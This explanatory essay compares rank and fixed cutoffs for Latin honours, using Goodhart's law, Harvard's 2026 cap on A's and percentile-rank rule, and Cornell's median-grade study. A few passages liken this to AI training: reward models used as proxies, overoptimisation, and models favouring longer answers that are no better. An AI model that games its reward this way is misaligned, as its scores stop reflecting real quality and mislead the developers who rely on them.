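# Honours by class rank and Goodhart's law: what top 5 percent cutoffs teach about AI trained and judged on relative scores

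## Rank cutoffs, fixed cutoffs and Goodhart's law

Latin honours are distinctions that many American universities print on the diplomas of their best graduates, usually at three levels, *cum laude* (with honour), *magna cum laude* (with great honour) and *summa cum laude* (with highest honour). A good number of universities reserve the highest for the top 5 percent of the class by grades. Grades are a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people care about, which here is roughly how much a student has learned and how good the student's work is. Students can move up the ranking by learning more, but also by looking for generous graders or enrolling where the competition is weak. What besides quality rises when distinction goes to the top 5 percent on a measured score?

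Developers of AI systems have a version of the same problem. They train a model by scoring its answers, often in comparison with other answers to the same question, and encouraging the ones that score well. They also compete for places on public leaderboards. The training score is a proxy too. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) explains that nobody has a universally good measure of a chatbot's answers, so developers train a second model, the reward model, on human judgments and use it to score the answers. Schools and universities have used ranked scores for much longer, and researchers have studied how students, teachers and institutions responded. It is still an open question how much of what they found applies to AI models trained and judged on relative scores.

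### Two ways to draw the line

American universities calculate a student's grade point average (GPA) by turning letter grades into numbers, usually with an A worth 4.0 and a B worth 3.0, and taking the mean across courses. A fixed cutoff for honours is a GPA that any number of students may reach. Wake Forest University used to require a 3.8 for summa cum laude, a 3.6 for magna and a 3.4 for cum laude, according to its student newspaper, Old Gold & Black. A rank cutoff gives honours to a set share of the class, whatever their GPAs. Wake Forest now gives summa to the top 5 percent. Columbia College also gives summa to the top 5 percent, with magna for the next 10 percent and cum laude for the 10 percent after that, according to its *Academic Honors* page. The University of Oregon Senate (2025) compared the rules of several universities and found that Michigan gives its highest distinction to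 the top 3 percent and Wisconsin gives a single distinction to the top 20 percent.

Boruff reported in *Too many star students* that the University of Notre Dame switched from fixed to rank cutoffs for two reasons. So many students were earning honours that the honours seemed to be losing their meaning, and some colleges seemed to award them more easily than others. Notre Dame therefore ranks students within their own college. This makes the college a student's comparison group, which matters as much under a rank cutoff as the student's own grades.

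Some rules combine rank and fixed cutoffs. UConn requires both a GPA of at least 3.7 and a place in the 95th percentile of the student's school or college. Under its *General (Latin) Honors* rule, Dartmouth awards summa to anyone whose average is at least the lowest average in the top 5 percent of the past three years' graduates. A department may also keep its own fixed cutoff alongside the college's rank cutoff. Harvard Computer Science, for example, usually requires at least a 3.5 for honours in the subject.

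### Inflation and compression

Notre Dame's first complaint is what one would expect from grade inflation, which Rosovsky and Hartley define in *Evaluation and the Academy* as a rise in GPAs over a long period without a corresponding rise in achievement. Times Higher Education, in *Grade Inflation* (2008), dates the term to the early 1970s, when American prices were rising at double-digit rates. In surveys that Rosovsky and Hartley cite, the share of grades at A-minus or higher grew from 7 percent in the late 1960s to 26 percent in 1993. Average scores on the SAT, the main university entrance test, fell by 5 percent over roughly the same years. The SAT comparison is weak evidence on its own, because applicants take the test before they start university, and Rosovsky and Hartley grant that such measures are far from perfect. They also point to growing enrolment in remedial courses.

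Unlike prices, grades have a maximum. When they keep rising, they crowd together near an A and stop separating students, which is called grade compression. *What Is Wrong With Grade Inflation (if Anything)?*, by Finefter-Rosenbluh and Levinson, treats compression as an ethical problem separate from the rise in grades over time.

Rank cutoffs do not fix grade compression. Yale has limited summa to the top 5 percent since 1988, and the Yale Daily News article *GPA cutoffs for Latin honors remain at record high* reported that the GPA cutoff had reached 3.98. If an A-minus counts as 3.7, a student with 32 equally weighted courses and otherwise straight As would reach 3.98 with two A-minuses but only 3.97 with three. At Duke, the Duke Chronicle's *A 4.0 standard* (2025) put the lowest GPA for any Latin honour at 3.934 in the arts and sciences college, and found that at least 33 percent of all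 students had earned a 4.0 in the fall term of 2024. Nobody could pick out a top 5 percent from that term's GPAs alone, because so many students tied for first.

### Goodhart's law

The general pattern got its name from monetary policy. Charles Goodhart joined the Bank of England in 1968, and the Bank asked him to find out whether the public's demand for money followed incomes and interest rates in a predictable way. Goodhart (1997) recalls in *Whither Now?* that it seemed to. The Bank used this result as one argument for lifting direct limits on lending, since a stable relationship would mean that adjusting interest rates gave it enough control. The limits were lifted in 1971, and within a couple of years the relationship had broken down. Banks were bidding so hard for deposits that some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they had just borrowed. A narrower measure of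 money, which the Bank had not picked as its main guide, remained predictable. Goodhart saw that in other countries, too, the relationship that failed worst almost always involved the measure the central bank had chosen. He made the point in a joking footnote for a conference in 1975. In the wording that Lambert quotes, a pattern found in past statistics is likely to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

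The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the best-known version of Goodhart's law in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British higher education: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Strathern credited the idea to Keith Hoskin and illustrated it with degree classes. The more everyone expects a 2.1 (an upper second-class degree), the less it helps to tell students apart.

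Neither wording explains how the collapse happens. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms, which often occur together. In the paper's basic setup, a regulator cares about a goal but sees only a proxy, and admits everything that scores above a threshold. An honours committee is a fair example of such a regulator.

*Regressional* Goodhart can occur even when nobody misbehaves. A GPA reflects both learning and luck, so a committee that picks the highest GPAs selects partly for luck. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, compare this to drafting a basketball team on height alone. They call it seemingly the easiest kind of Goodhart to overcome, because a statistician can correct for the noise by moving each score towards the average. If luck plays an equally large part in every student's GPA, however, this correction leaves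 their order unchanged, so the same 5 percent get honours and the committee only learns to expect less of them.

*Extremal* Goodhart happens when the proxy tracks the goal over the ordinary range but stops tracking it at the extreme. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limits. A grading scale that stops at A has the same flaw. Two students with a 2.8 and a 3.6 have probably learned different amounts. The difference between a 3.97 and a 3.99 may come only from two A-minuses, or from a habit of avoiding hard courses.

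In the *causal* kind, somebody raises the proxy in a way that does not affect the goal. The simplest example in Manheim and Garrabrant is a teacher who changes the grades. In a subtler one, a teacher drills general test-taking skills, which weakens the correlation between scores on two tests. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an AI equivalent involving answer length. If longer answers tend to be better because informative answers are often long, a reward model may learn to favour length itself. Developers who select the answers it scores highly then get longer answers that are no better.

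*Adversarial* Goodhart involves a second party with its own aims. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the story, perhaps a legend, of British officials in India who paid for dead cobras and so led people to breed cobras. A student who drops a hard physics course to protect a GPA is responding to the reward in a similar way. So is the teacher who changes grades, if the university relies on them and the teacher does not.

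### How good are the top 5 percent?

Some arithmetic shows how much these effects cost. Suppose scores in a large class follow the normal distribution, the bell curve. The top 5 percent are then the students more than 1.64 standard deviations above the mean, and as a group they average 2.06 standard deviations above it. Their quality is less exceptional than their scores. If quality also follows a bell curve, and *r* is the correlation between score and quality, then in standard deviations of quality

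average quality of the top 5 percent = 2.06 × *r*.

Manheim and Garrabrant model the regressional case by making the score the sum of the goal and normally distributed noise. Suppose quality has a variance of 1 and luck in grading has an independent variance of 0.25. The score then has a variance of 1.25, and its correlation with quality is *r* = 1/√1.25, or about 0.89. The top 5 percent average 2.31 in score and 1.84 in quality on the same scale, and the difference of 0.47 is luck.

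Now suppose students also game their scores, some more than others, in ways unrelated to quality, and the gaming has a variance of 0.75. The variance of the score rises to 2 and *r* falls to 0.71. The top 5 percent now average 2.92 in score and 1.46 in quality, so they have higher scores than the earlier winners but lower quality. To find winners as good as before, the university would have to restrict the honour to about the top 1 percent. Even so, winners who average 1.46 standard deviations above the mean in quality are much better than students picked at random, so a ranking can still carry a lot of information after considerable gaming.

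Under these assumptions, a stricter cutoff always selects better winners, though their quality rises by less than their scores do. This result depends on the bell curve. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the effect of heavy optimisation depends on the tails of the gap between measure and goal, meaning how often very large errors occur. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which pushing the measure further doesn't help the goal, from a strong one, under which it harms the goal, and long tails make the strong one more likely.

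Suppose that in the earlier class, with luck but no gaming, 2 percent of the students, of average quality, get the exam answers and finish above everyone else. The top 5 percent then average 1.21 in quality. If the university responds by restricting the honour to the top 2 percent, its winners average zero, the same as the whole class.

AI developers call a similar pattern overoptimisation. As they train a model to score higher on a proxy, its true quality first improves and then stalls or declines. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. An overoptimised model does get better at earning the score, on new questions as well as old, but the score never quite measured true quality.

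A clear strength of rank cutoffs is that they select the same students when everyone's scores rise equally. If every score rose by half a standard deviation while the work stayed the same, about 12.6 percent of students would pass a fixed cutoff that 5 percent used to pass. Under a rank cutoff, only the GPA needed for honours would change. Dartmouth's rule falls in between because its cutoff lags behind current grades. If scores rose by a tenth of a standard deviation a year, about 7 percent of each class would pass.

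Because the number of honours never changes, a rank cutoff also makes grade inflation harder to see. A column in the Chicago Maroon (2019), the University of Chicago's student newspaper, argued that moving the Dean's List, an honour roll, from a GPA cutoff to percentile ranks had let the university avoid publicising how far grades had risen. The criticism is fair wherever a university doesn't disclose the GPA needed to qualify. At Yale and Duke, the student newspapers publish that GPA, so anyone can see it rise.

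Real inflation is not uniform, though, because grades have a ceiling. Suppose generous grading halves the score gap between a strong student and an average one, while luck shifts scores as much as before. The correlation between score and quality drops from 0.89 to 0.71, the same level as with gaming, and the top 5 percent again average 1.46 in quality. This happens without any cheating, and the university still honours exactly 5 percent of the class.

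### Five ways to rise

A student can move up a ranking in five ways. Rank cutoffs and fixed cutoffs reward these ways differently.

1. Do better work. Score and quality rise together, which is the result the university hopes for. It pays under either cutoff.

2. Raise the score without better work. A student can learn the format of the exam instead of the subject, write the essay the grader is known to like, or cheat. This also pays under either cutoff, and it is the gaming in the arithmetic above.

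3. Get the grader to relax. Teachers have reasons to give way. Rosovsky and Hartley cite research in which courses with higher grades received better student evaluations, and universities use those evaluations in decisions on promotion and pay. Under a fixed cutoff every student gains when graders soften. Under a rank cutoff a student gains only if their own graders soften more than other people's do, so the advantage lies in finding the lenient ones.

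4. Move to a weaker comparison group. Take two colleges with the same spread of scores, one of them averaging a full standard deviation above the other. A student who is one standard deviation above the mean of the stronger college stands in its top 16 percent. With the same work and the same grading, that student would stand in the top 2.3 percent of the weaker one. A fixed cutoff offers nothing for such a move unless the grading is also easier there.

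5. Lower the others. Keeping back notes or misleading a classmate does nothing for a student's own GPA, so it is pointless under a fixed cutoff. Under a rank cutoff it can help, and it helps most in small groups: one rival fewer matters a great deal when twenty people compete for one place, and hardly at all when a thousand compete for fifty. Dartmouth's rule removes most of the motive, because students there have to match graduates who have already left.

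## Harvard's highest honours: from a grade cutoff to percentile rank

For about thirty years, Harvard has been fixing how it chooses summa cum laude graduates. It started with a GPA cutoff, then switched to a fixed share of the class, and will stop using GPA to choose them in fall 2027.

### From a cutoff to a share of the class

Between 1985 and 1996, Harvard's Administrative Board set the GPA needed for summa each year. According to Harvard Magazine's *Summa Circumscripta*, the board slowly raised the GPA cutoff to hold the number of summas steady, so it worked much like a rank cutoff. From 1993 the board kept it at 14 on the 15-point scale Harvard then used, an A-minus average, because some members felt that differences above that level meant little. Grades kept rising, and in June 1996, 116 seniors graduated summa, 6.8 percent of the class and 46 percent more than the year before.

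The faculty voted unanimously in early 1997 to go back to the historic 4 to 5 percent. They also required departments to point to evidence besides grades, such as a substantial piece of independent work or a general examination, and a six-person committee reviewed the nominees' records. That June, 75 seniors, or 4.8 percent, graduated summa.

The lower honours were still easy to get. Pedersen, Wolcowitz and O'Keefe (2002), in *Report on the Review of Grading Practices and the Determination of Honors*, showed that around 90 percent of the classes of 1999 to 2001 graduated with honours. The Faculty Council, a committee of elected professors, worried that raising the GPA cutoffs to fix this would push grades up further and make students plan their courses around their GPAs even more. It preferred to fix the shares at about 5 percent summa, 15 percent magna and 30 percent cum laude in a field.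 In the class of 2001, this plan would have raised the share of students without honours from 10 to 47 percent. Pedersen and colleagues estimated that about 100 of these students would have written a thesis, and warned that some students might stop writing one.

The present rules follow the plan closely. According to Harvard Computer Science, summa goes to at most the top 5 percent, summa and magna together to 20 percent, and all honours in a field to 50 percent. Up to 10 percent can get a separate cum laude for their overall record. A summa candidate also needs the department's highest honours, which in computer science require an outstanding thesis. GPA then decides which of these candidates fall within the limit.

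### Grades run out of room

The fixed shares set how many students got honours, but GPA still determined which ones. Meanwhile, A's rose from 24 percent of all grades in 2005 to 40.3 percent in 2015 and 60.2 percent in 2025, according to *Re-Centering Academics at Harvard College* by Claybaugh (2025), Harvard's dean of undergraduate education.

The share of A's is higher when only letter grades are counted. Harvard's Subcommittee on Grading, which designed the current reform, wrote in *A proposal for updating grading policies* (2026) that two-thirds of letter grades were A's and almost 85 percent were A's or A-minuses. Schwartz (2026), in *An Improved Grade Cap Amendment*, found that 63.1 percent of undergraduates' letter grades in 2024–25 were A's. The 24 and 60.2 percent figures come from a single series, so they can be compared with each other but not with these.

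The summa cutoff rose from 3.934 in 2017 to 3.987 in May 2026, according to the *Honors* page of the Harvard FAS Registrar's Office. That allows one A-minus in 32 courses, compared with two under Yale's 3.98 cutoff. The Subcommittee on Grading reported that Harvard now has to calculate GPAs to five decimal places to decide who is eligible. The Sophia Freund Prize is meant for the one summa graduate with the highest GPA, but so many students tie that the number of winners has risen sharply since 2010. In a survey of the class of 2026 by The Harvard Crimson, the student newspaper, just under 21 percent of seniors reported a GPA that rounds to 4.0. The subcommittee warned that students with a perfect 4.0 would soon outnumber the summa places.

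The evidence gives little indication of whether the students simply got better. They reported spending 6.30 hours a week on each course outside class in spring 2025, up from 5.55 in spring 2015, but more hours don't necessarily mean more learning. Nearly all the faculty Claybaugh's office surveyed said that grades had drifted away from the quality of the work, but professors' memories of earlier students are an unreliable basis for comparison. The subcommittee argued that if everyone's work improved, the standard for an A ought to rise too, because Harvard's handbook reserves the grade for "extraordinary distinction". That is a good argument for honours, which compare students by design, but a weaker one for a student who wants a grade to show how well they learned the material.

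### Why nobody could grade strictly alone

Instructors at Harvard compete for students, because high enrolments guarantee teaching jobs for graduate students and can win a department new faculty positions. This gives instructors a reason to grade generously. Students look for courses that seem to guarantee an A. "We are terrified of the A-," one told Claybaugh's office. The fear makes sense when GPAs are nearly the same, because a single lower grade then drops a student many places in the ranking. As students choose safer courses, their GPAs move even closer together, and an A-minus drops them further still. The Faculty Council had hoped in 2002 that fixed shares would discourage this kind of calculation, but evidently they did not do so enough.

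Course evaluations add to the pressure. Every instructor has had to take part since 2008, and their "Q scores" can matter for jobs and tenure. An internal analysis that Claybaugh cites found that grades predicted Q scores only slightly, and that workload did not predict them at all. Instructors believed otherwise, and about half of those surveyed said they could not give students the grades they had earned.

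In September 2025 Claybaugh asked the faculty to voluntarily give fewer A's. The share of A's fell to 53.4 percent that fall, according to an email quoted by Fox News. But Claybaugh told a faculty meeting that the evaluations of instructors who had graded harder "plummeted", according to Harvard Magazine's *Faculty Postpone Vote on Grade Inflation Reforms* (2026). Both this and the internal analysis could be true, though they seem to conflict. When almost every course gives high grades, small differences between courses may hardly affect evaluations, but an instructor who suddenly grades much harder than colleagues may still receive worse evaluations.

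The restraint was also uneven. Rinard (2026), in *I Voted for the Cap on A's*, reported that A's in philosophy courses rose from 30 percent of grades in 2015–16 to 66 percent in 2025–26, the year of the appeal.

Economists and political scientists call this a collective-action problem. Most instructors would be better off if everyone graded more strictly, but each loses students and goodwill by doing it alone. Generous grading attracts extra students only until other instructors match it. In remarks recorded in Harvard Faculty of Arts and Sciences' *FAS Faculty Meeting (March 3, 2026)*, subcommittee member Alisha Holland argued that junior faculty, women and minorities best understand what instructors lose by grading strictly. Harvard Magazine's *Faculty Set to Vote on Grade Inflation Proposal* (2026) reports that some junior professors told the subcommittee they would be relieved to have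 cover for the grades they wanted to give.

Annabel Kim, a professor of Romance languages, proposed instead to remove the pressure by replacing the numerical Q scores with written comments from students. The faculty applauded. Her plan would address only one cause of the rise in grades, since instructors would still compete for enrolments. Some of the rise had little to do with competition. Claybaugh said that the College had urged instructors to remember that many students were struggling, and that many instructors had responded by grading more leniently, especially in the year of remote teaching. Many had also replaced big exams with frequent small assignments, which tend to reward effort.

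### The votes of May 2026

The Faculty of Arts and Sciences, which teaches Harvard's undergraduates, voted on three measures in May 2026, according to its article *Faculty decisively approve grading changes*. It passed a cap on A's by 458 to 201 and approved the average percentile rank (APR) for honours and prizes by 498 to 157. Both start in fall 2027. It rejected, by 364 to 292, a third measure that would have added a "satisfactory-plus" (SAT+) grade in courses that opt out of the cap by grading students only as satisfactory or unsatisfactory. Harvard's Standing Committee on Undergraduate Educational Policy had suggested SAT+ in *Revisions to Proposal for Updating Grading Policies* (2026) because students found a bare pass demotivating, but it admitted that the new grade might also inflate.

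The cap limits A's in a course to 20 percent of its undergraduates, plus four. An instructor can give six A's in a seminar of ten, 24 in a course of 100 and 34 in a lecture of 150. The cap does not limit A-minuses. If instructors use the whole allowance, about a third of letter grades will be A's.

The subcommittee noted that about 60 percent of courses already complied with the cap. This is surprising when A's make up 60 percent of grades, but most Harvard courses are tiny, and their instructors can give most students an A without exceeding the cap. By Schwartz's count, the 1,319 courses with at most 12 undergraduates had only 7,201 enrolments, while the 912 larger ones had 49,367.

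Schwartz, a Harvard physicist, thought this was the proposal's main flaw. Under the cap, small courses could still give 71 percent A's, down from 77 percent, while larger courses would have to drop from 61 to 27 percent. Schwartz proposed a limit of 0.2*N* + 0.6√*N*, rounded up, for a course of *N* students. He assumed that each student independently has a 20 percent chance of being extraordinary, so the number of extraordinary students averages 0.2*N*, with a standard deviation of 0.4√*N*. For 95 percent of courses to have enough A's, the limit must be 1.645 standard deviations above the average, which adds 0.66√*N*. Schwartz reduced this to 0.6√*N* because the bell-curve approximation is too generous in small classes. A seminar of ten would get four A's instead of six, and small courses as a whole could give 51 percent A's.

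One reply is that strong students choose small advanced courses, so the students in them are not a random sample of the College. Schwartz granted that students in a class are not independent, but argued that distinction in an advanced course should mean standing out among other advanced students. The two sides therefore disagreed mainly about whom to compare students with. The cap that passed kept the plus four.

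### How the percentile rank works

To calculate a student's percentile rank in a course of *n* students, the registrar will count the student's place *r* from the bottom and work out

percentile rank = (*r* − 1)/(*n* − 1).

The lowest-ranked student in a course gets 0 and the highest gets 1, or the 100th percentile. Tied students each receive the average of the places they occupy. A student's APR is the average of these ranks across their letter-graded courses, and it won't appear on transcripts.

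Suppose 20 students in a course of 100 get an A and the rest get an A-minus. Counting from the bottom, the A-minus students occupy places 1 to 80, which average 40.5, so each has a percentile rank of 39.5/99, or about the 40th percentile. The A students average place 90.5 and rank near the 90th percentile. If the instructor gives 70 A's, the A-minus students drop to about the 15th percentile and the A students to near the 65th.

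| Course (everyone without an A gets an A-minus) | Percentile rank of an A | Percentile rank of an A-minus |
|---|---|---|
| 100 students, 20 A's | 90 | 40 |
| 100 students, 70 A's | 65 | 15 |
| 10 students, 6 A's | 72 | 17 |
| Any size, all A's | 50 | none given |

Whatever grades an instructor gives, the percentile ranks in a course average 50. A lenient instructor can therefore raise every student's GPA but not every student's APR, so honours candidates have much less reason to seek out generous graders.

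Instructors may also send the registrar the scores behind the letter grades. If the scores of the 20 A students all differ, they spread out between the 81st and 100th percentiles instead of sharing the 90th. But any difference in score, however small, then counts as a full place. In a seminar of ten, one place is worth 11 percentile points, and luck may well decide it. Averaging over many courses should even out much of that luck.

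Sending scores is optional, and an instructor's choice can change a student's rank. The best student in a seminar with six A's ranks at the 72nd percentile if the instructor sends only letter grades, and at the 100th if the instructor sends scores. An ambitious student therefore has a reason to find out which instructors send scores before choosing a course.

### Incentives that cancel and incentives that don't

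The subcommittee presented the cap and APR as a package in which each corrects the other. The cap alone would draw students into small courses, where A's remain plentiful. APR makes those courses riskier, since a student who misses an A in the seminar of ten falls to the 17th percentile. The cap also limits how far a course can attract students by giving A's. The subcommittee conceded that students might look for light workloads instead of easy grading, but thought that "even that is progress".

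Courses that opt out must grade students as satisfactory or unsatisfactory. The subcommittee rejected an option that would have let instructors give unlimited letter grades in courses that didn't count towards GPA or APR, because students could have put all their effort into a few ranked courses and filled the rest of their transcripts with easy A's. The subcommittee expected few students to want a transcript full of "satisfactory" grades.

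Students can still gain by choosing courses with weaker classmates. This raises GPA only where the instructor grades on a curve, but it raises APR in every course. The cap increases the gain because weaker classmates leave more of the limited A's available. Faculty at the April meeting worried that students would enrol in language courses below their level. The subcommittee's February proposal would have let an easier and a harder version of a course share their allowance of A's, so that nobody lost an A by choosing the harder one. The revised motion omits this provision, which would not have changed the percentile ranks anyway.

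Students can also have fewer courses ranked by taking letter-graded courses pass/fail, and some decide late in the semester, when they have a fair idea of where they stand. The registrar currently requires 96 credits of letter grades for honours, or 24 courses at the usual four credits each, so a student who takes 32 could leave out eight. If the student's percentile ranks vary from course to course with a standard deviation of 20 points, leaving out the lowest eight would raise the average by roughly 8 points. That is an upper limit, since nobody can predict all their worst ranks, but the gain could easily decide who gets summa.

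### Does APR pick better students?

The subcommittee calculated GPA and APR for the class of 2025 and found a rank correlation of about 94 percent between them, where 100 percent would mean identical order. APR also separated the students who were tied with a 4.0 GPA.

A correlation over the whole class can obscure large changes in which students rank at the top. If GPA and APR followed a joint bell curve with that correlation, somewhat more than a quarter of the top 5 percent by GPA would fall outside the top 5 percent by APR. This is only a rough guide, because real GPAs pile up at 4.0.

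The subcommittee also considered z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations a grade lies above or below the course average. Another option was to subtract the course average from each grade. These measures and APR had rank correlations of 0.98 to 0.99, so the choice among them matters much less than the decision to give up GPA. The subcommittee chose percentile ranks because they are easy to understand and less sensitive to extreme scores.

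Z-scores can be very sensitive to small differences in grades. Suppose 99 students in a course get an A and one gets an A-minus. The A-minus lies almost ten standard deviations below the average, enough to lower that student's mean z-score over 32 courses by about 0.3. Under APR the student gets a zero for the course and the others get about 50, which is harsh but limited. The drawback of percentile ranks is that nobody can rise above the 100th percentile, so a student who finishes far ahead of the class gets no more credit than one who barely comes first. Z-scores reflect the size of the lead, which may well be worth knowing for an award meant to find the very best students.

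Relative measures can correlate highly with each other without any of them tracking quality. The subcommittee faced this problem when it asked whether APR would shift honours between the humanities and the sciences. It found differences that varied from year to year, with no consistent trend. If it had found one, deciding whether GPA or APR was the unfair measure would have required "some notion of ground truth to compare against, which we don't have". Theses and general examinations, the evidence the faculty turned to in 1997, could provide a partial check.

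### Collaboration, selective courses and the arts

In a student government survey, 85 percent of respondents opposed the cap, according to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Faculty Approve a Cap on A Grades* (2026). A common fear was that classmates would stop helping one another. In *Fewer A’s Shouldn’t Mean Fewer Friends*, Yu (2026), a chemistry student, described the nightmare of study groups where pre-medical students feed each other wrong answers, but replied that students will still need each other because many problem sets are too hard to do alone. In *Key Points for Deliberation*, Harvard's summary of the case for the reform, the College observed that few students think they would sabotage a classmate. This is weak evidence, since few people would admit to it. Experiments in which people compete for prizes provide better evidence. Stephanie Burt, an English professor who voted for the cap,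 accepted that it would discourage collaboration in some courses and called this "a price worth paying".

Rinard, a philosophy professor who also voted for the cap, designed a course to protect collaboration. Written exams, marked against a fixed standard, decide whether a student's grade is in the A range. Two very hard multiple-choice exams then separate the A's from the A-minuses. Rinard says that helping a friend with the written exams can't lower a student's own mark on them.

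Under APR, helping a friend can slightly lower the helper's own rank. If the friend rises from a B-plus to tie with the helper at A-minus, the helper loses half a place. That lowers the helper's percentile rank by half a point in a course of 100 and by 5.6 points in a seminar of ten. Averaged over 32 courses, even the larger loss comes to less than 0.2 points. Students who are terrified of an A-minus may not work this out, but those who do have little reason to refuse to help, except perhaps right at the summa cutoff.

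The Crimson's editorial board, in *Where the Grade Cap Falls Flat* (2026), objected that relative grading makes little sense in courses that already select their students. Mathematics 55, which is famously demanding, and the Harvard-Radcliffe Orchestra, which holds auditions, attract people who have distinguished themselves elsewhere. The subcommittee answered that an A-minus still certifies full mastery and that instructors can opt out.

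Pedersen and colleagues had encountered "the Math 55 problem" in 2002, when Harvard was thinking of printing each course's share of A's on transcripts. They didn't take it very seriously, because people who read transcripts know that Math 55 is harder than Math 1 and can make allowances. Readers can still do this with letter grades, but the registrar will make no allowance when averaging a middling rank in Math 55 with a student's other ranks to calculate APR.

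Courses began adjusting to Harvard's cap in autumn 2026, a year before it was due to take effect. The Harvard Crimson's *As the Grade Cap Looms* (2026) reports that Claybaugh urged the faculty to treat it as an "absolute maximum" already, and that several large introductory courses agreed to comply. Some courses had become more demanding before that. In *More Work, Fewer Screens* (2026), the Crimson found that students in "Sleep", long known as an easy course, reported nearly four hours of work a week outside class, up from about two in spring 2024.

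Arts courses will have to reduce their share of A's the most. In the latest figures, 91 percent of undergraduates in theatre, dance and media courses received an A. David Levine, who teaches in the department, aims to give A's to no more than 30 percent of students in one course and has added a detailed rubric with points. Federico Cortese, who conducts the orchestra, isn't comfortable ranking its members against each other and would accept pass/fail grading if every performance course adopted it. He argues that otherwise students' work in music would count for less than similar work in courses that still give grades.

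Peter Simpson, who teaches movement-based acting, now gives more weight to weekly writing, attendance and punctuality, because students can see exactly why they lost marks on them. They are easier to grade than acting, but a student can do well on them without acting any better. Simpson is aware of this problem and doesn't yet know how to grade a gifted performer who struggles with the more measurable tasks.

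## Cornell and Wellesley: how grading rules change the courses students take

When Harvard's faculty voted to cap A's and use percentile rank for honours, they could only guess how the new rules would affect students' choice of courses. Cornell University and Wellesley College had changed their rules years earlier, and economists at both had measured what students did. Cornell published information about grades but left instructors free to grade as they liked, while Wellesley limited grades, but only in some courses. Economists call such cases natural experiments because the changes weren't designed as research, but their known timing makes the effects easier to pick out.

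### Cornell puts its median grades online

In April 1996 Cornell's Faculty Senate voted to publish each course's median grade on the internet and to print it on transcripts next to the student's own grade. According to *Grade Information and Grade Inflation* (Bar, Kadiyali and Zussman, 2009), the senate hoped that fairer recognition would encourage students "to take courses in which the median grade is relatively low". It reasoned that a B-minus in a large course with a median of C-plus is often a stronger performance than a B-plus in a large course with a median of A. A GPA, however, counts the B-minus as 2.7 and the B-plus as 3.3.

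Cornell published median course grades online from 1998, but could not add them to transcripts until it had a new student record system. The Cornell Daily Sun's *Study Finds Median Grade Reports Lead to Inflation* (2007) reported that only students entering in 2008 or later would have medians on their transcripts. For ten years, then, students could look up which courses graded generously, while the transcripts that employers and graduate schools read did not include this information.

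Bar and Zussman (2005), in *Quest for Knowledge and Pursuit of Grades*, an early version of the study, used a simple model to work out what students would do. It has two courses, one at each end of a line. A student's taste is a point on the line, and the further a course lies from that point, the less the student enjoys it. Students also differ in ability, which determines their rank *r* among their classmates, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. In a course with median grade *M*, a student of rank *r* expects

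grade = 2(1 − *M*)*r* + 2*M* − 1,

where 1 is the highest possible grade. The top student gets a 1 however strict the course is, the middle student gets *M*, and the bottom student gets 2*M* − 1. Lenient grading therefore helps weak students most and the very best student not at all.

In Bar and Zussman's example, the lenient course has a median grade of 0.875 and the strict one 0.625. The bottom student gets 0.75 in the lenient course and 0.25 in the strict one. If nobody knows the medians, students choose by taste and half take each course. If everybody knows them, 65 percent take the lenient course, including three-quarters of the weakest students but still only half of the strongest. The average grade rises from 0.75 to 0.79, although neither instructor grades differently. Because strong students are more likely to stay in the strict course, the lenient one has weaker classmates. That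 makes a good rank there easier to get, which slightly increases the course's appeal.

Bar and Zussman took three predictions from the model to test. Publishing median grades should draw students toward leniently graded courses, this effect should be weakest for the most able students, and the shift toward those courses should raise average grades.

### What students did with the medians

The registrar gave Bar and Zussman more than 800,000 records from 1990 to 2004, each showing one undergraduate's grade in one course in the College of Arts and Sciences. They checked whether a course drew more students after a year with a high median grade. Because they compared each course with itself over time, a subject's general popularity could not distort the result. Before Cornell put the medians online, enrolment did not depend on the previous median. Afterwards, a median one letter grade higher,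 such as an A instead of a B, was associated with 18 percent more students.

This estimate covers courses above the introductory level that ran once a year and had at least ten students. Bar and Zussman expected the strongest response there, because Cornell did not publish medians for smaller courses and many courses that ran every semester were compulsory. When they included all courses, the effect was too small to distinguish from chance. The effect in economics courses was much larger, about 45 percent, but was statistically significant only for the later years.

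Traffic on the medians website supports Bar and Zussman's explanation, though something else could have changed at Cornell around 1998. Between 2002 and 2004 the site had 48 visits a day outside registration periods, 85 while students could add or drop courses, and 103 while they signed up for the next semester. One student told The Cornell Daily Sun that she compared medians and workloads before choosing a course. Bar and Zussman acknowledge that a high median may reflect good teaching instead of lenient grading. If so, some of these students were looking for good teachers, though students had shown no such interest before the medians went online.

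To test the second prediction, Bar and Zussman used SAT scores. When a course's previous median was a full letter grade higher, the share of its students with an SAT score of at least 1,450 was 4.5 percentage points lower, compared with an average share of 35 percent. This evidence is weaker because the SAT had changed its scoring in 1995, so they could use only the years from 1999 on and had no earlier period for comparison. The result shows that high scorers were less drawn to lenient courses than their classmates were, but it doesn't show that publishing the medians caused the difference.

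The average grade in the college rose from 3.10 in 1990 to about 3.30 in 2004, climbing steadily after 1998. Estimates vary of how much the shift in enrolment contributed. Bar and Zussman's simulation put the contribution at 0.02 grade points, but they called it crude, and it let students move up by only one step, such as from a course with a B median to one with a B-plus. According to *Degrading the Grade* (2026), a paper on how instructors grade, the 2009 study attributed about 45 percent of the later rise to the shift and found no response by the faculty. Figures in Senzon's *University Says Goodbye to Grade Medians* (2024) also suggest that the shift contributed. Between 1990–97 and 1998–2004, the share of courses with a median in the A range grew by about 16 percent, while enrolment in them grew by over 42 percent.

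Honours depend more on the order of the students than on their average, and the effect on order looks larger. Bar and Zussman ranked each year's graduating economics majors twice, once by ordinary GPA and once after dividing every grade by the average grade in its course. The mean squared difference between the two rankings was more than three times as large for students who graduated from 2001 on, who could consult the medians throughout their degree, as for those who graduated between 1994 and 1997. Since this measure squares the differences, a typical student's two ranks were a little under twice as far apart. The adjusted ranking is also an imperfect measure of merit, because dividing by a course's average makes no allowance for strong classmates. But the growing gap suggests that a student's GPA rank had come to depend more on which courses the student took.

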